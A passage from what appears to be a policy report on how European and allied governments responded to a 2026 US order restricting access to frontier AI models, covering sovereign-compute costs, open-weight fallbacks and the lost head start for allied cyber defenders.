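| European Commission's technological sovereignty package | Early June 2026 | No |
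| British consortium's plan for a national open-weight model | By 9 June 2026 | No |
| Macron's promise of more money for French AI | 17 June 2026 | Yes |
| EU plan for seven "gigafactories", or large AI computing centres | November 2026 | Partly, because an earlier plan had four or five |

The clearest reaction is Macron's promise, which he described as insurance in case international cooperation broke down. The EU's plan is much larger. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen put the cost of its seven centres at about €30 billion, Xinhua reported in November. The EU's distrust of American technology companies was growing before June, so the order probably strengthened the case for spending that many officials already wanted.

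Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, described the mood in June as a general anxiety about relying on others and a desire to do something about it, "whatever that is". Governments can announce plans quickly, but a data centre or a competitive model takes years to build, so projects announced in 2026 can't yet have reduced that reliance much.

Many companies outside Europe and Asia's national programmes also use open-weight models for ordinary commercial reasons. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a survey of companies backed by the American start-up investor Y Combinator, in which nearly half of those that replied ran most of their live services on such models. The survey was reported by a group that campaigns for access to open models. If it is even roughly right, a European company may have switched to an open-weight model to save money, so the switch isn't strong evidence that it feared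 an American cutoff.

RUSI also points to customers in Africa, Latin America and Asia. Singapore already builds its national AI programme on Alibaba's Qwen models, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to African and Latin American buyers. The June order didn't cause these developments either, but it gives governments choosing between American and Chinese suppliers a good example of what can go wrong with a hosted American model.

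### Running a model and training one

What allies can afford depends on which part of the job they want to do themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski separate running a capable model under national control, which many states can manage, from training a frontier model, which they consider unrealistic for every country except the United States and China. Their cost estimates are rough:

| What the money buys | Approximate cost |
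|---|---|
| Adapting an open-weight model to a national language or a special subject | Under $10 million a model |
| Testing models independently and training people to run them | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Computers that run models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| A cluster of 100,000 chips, the usual unit of frontier computing in 2026 | $3–5 billion |
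| A one-gigawatt AI data centre | Nearly $40 billion |

The cluster works out at $30,000 to $50,000 a chip, including the equipment around it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for running Kimi K3. At the same price per chip, that would cost:

64 × $30,000 = $1.9 million

64 × $50,000 = $3.2 million

A ministry would need several such groups of chips, plus electricity and staff, but most rich countries could easily pay for that. They would have a fallback that no foreign government can switch off. Woodward and Rogoyski advise these countries to store the weights themselves, because a government can block a download site or a hosting company as easily as an API. They also recommend regularly practicing switching critical work to the local model, so that a cutoff makes the service worse but doesn't stop it.

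Training is different because the price keeps rising. The cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown by 2.4 times a year since 2016, or 3.5 times a year since 2020. A country that spent $500 million to match the frontier this year would need between $2.9 billion and $6.1 billion to do it again two years later:

$500 million × 2.4² = $2.9 billion

$500 million × 3.5² = $6.1 billion

Growth may slow as electricity and capital run short. Matching the capability of older models keeps getting cheaper, so a determined country can always build one as capable as last year's.

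Europe's seven gigafactories will together have about 700,000 chips if each has about 100,000, as the earlier plan intended. SpaceX's Colossus 2 already has about 550,000 at one site. Britain's best public AI computer, Isambard-AI, uses about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster uses 130 to 180 megawatts.

A national programme does not remove the American suppliers either. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an April 2026 index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. About 70 per cent of the national AI projects it tracked had at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. The Emirates and Japan accounted for over two-thirds of the money disclosed. The think tank concludes that a country that builds its own data centres to escape American cloud companies mostly ends up depending on another layer of American technology.

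That conclusion is slightly too pessimistic, because relying on foreign chips is less risky than relying on foreign hosted models. Washington can block the next shipment of chips, but those already in a French data centre will keep working, whereas a hosted model can stop in the middle of a job. A country that relies on imported chips instead of hosted models therefore has several years' warning before it loses capacity, rather than ninety minutes.

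The United States gives its own agencies similar advice. In a memorandum of 5 June, the president told the national-security agencies to use models from several suppliers, commercial or open-source, and to keep control of the systems that run them.

### The cost to allied defenders

Allied defenders had less time with the best tools because of the order and the lists that followed. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that in early June Andrew Strait, of Britain's AI Security Institute, thought open-weight models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems. If so, ENISA's wait of just over three months used up about half to two-thirds of its possible head start.

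The actual dates support much the same conclusion. On 4 November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was about as good as Mythos 5 at attacking company networks.

| Who | Start of access to Mythos 5 | Head start before 4 November |
|---|---|---|
| US organisations that Commerce approved | 26 June | 131 days |
| ENISA | About 10 September | 55 days |

ENISA lost 76 days compared with the American organisations. It then needed time to test the model before using it to help anyone. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the worst case for an ally, in which its defenders lose the frontier model while its attackers keep using something nearly as good.

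Allies didn't lose all the benefits of Mythos, however. When an American organisation uses it to fix a flaw in a web browser, every user of that browser benefits, including those in allied countries. The loss is greatest for software that only one country uses, such as a national tax system or a regional hospital's booking service, because American defenders have no reason to check it.

Much defensive work doesn't need a frontier model either. Weaker models can sort through security logs, review code and decide which patches to install first. Woodward and Rogoyski also note that the AI-run attacks seen so far mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. They think a country with little money would almost certainly gain more today from fixing those than from training a model. The order therefore weakened security only slightly for most allied organisations,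 but it had a larger effect on the few expert teams that look for unknown flaws in critical systems.

Those teams' findings would help Washington. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in a crisis, such as an AI-enabled financial crash. The order was also oddly targeted for a security measure, because it kept out allied defenders but would have let in American criminals with accounts if Anthropic had been able to apply it as written.

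### Could access lists strengthen alliances?

The American government has a reasonable case for keeping access lists short. Every organisation that gets Mythos gives attackers another set of accounts to steal, and Washington can check an American power company more easily than a foreign one.

A list that included allies from the start could even bring them closer, because they would get something valuable that rivals don't and have a reason to protect it by enforcing the same rules at home. There are already signs of this. By September, Glasswing had about 200 members, including NATO, and Anthropic had earlier planned to add organisations in more than 15 countries. OpenAI briefed officials from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance on its cyber model in April, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

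But a list reassures the people on it only if they know how they were chosen and what could get them removed. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend terms like those in energy and defence supply agreements, with published criteria, consultation before any restriction, exemptions for allies and some remedy if access stops. The 2026 lists, by contrast, came from private letters and company decisions. Chatham House says a scheme for certain countries would make other countries more afraid of being left behind, so even a well-run list would do some diplomatic harm.

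Defenders of the American approach can also argue that the damage was slight, because the outage was short and users came back. The Commission kept asking for Mythos after losing it, and Legion, the software company that sued over the order, dropped its case when the models returned. For a business that had built a product on Fable, waiting 18 days was probably cheaper than rebuilding the product around another model.

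Their return doesn't show that they trust the supply, though. European drivers and airlines kept using GPS while their governments were paying for Galileo.
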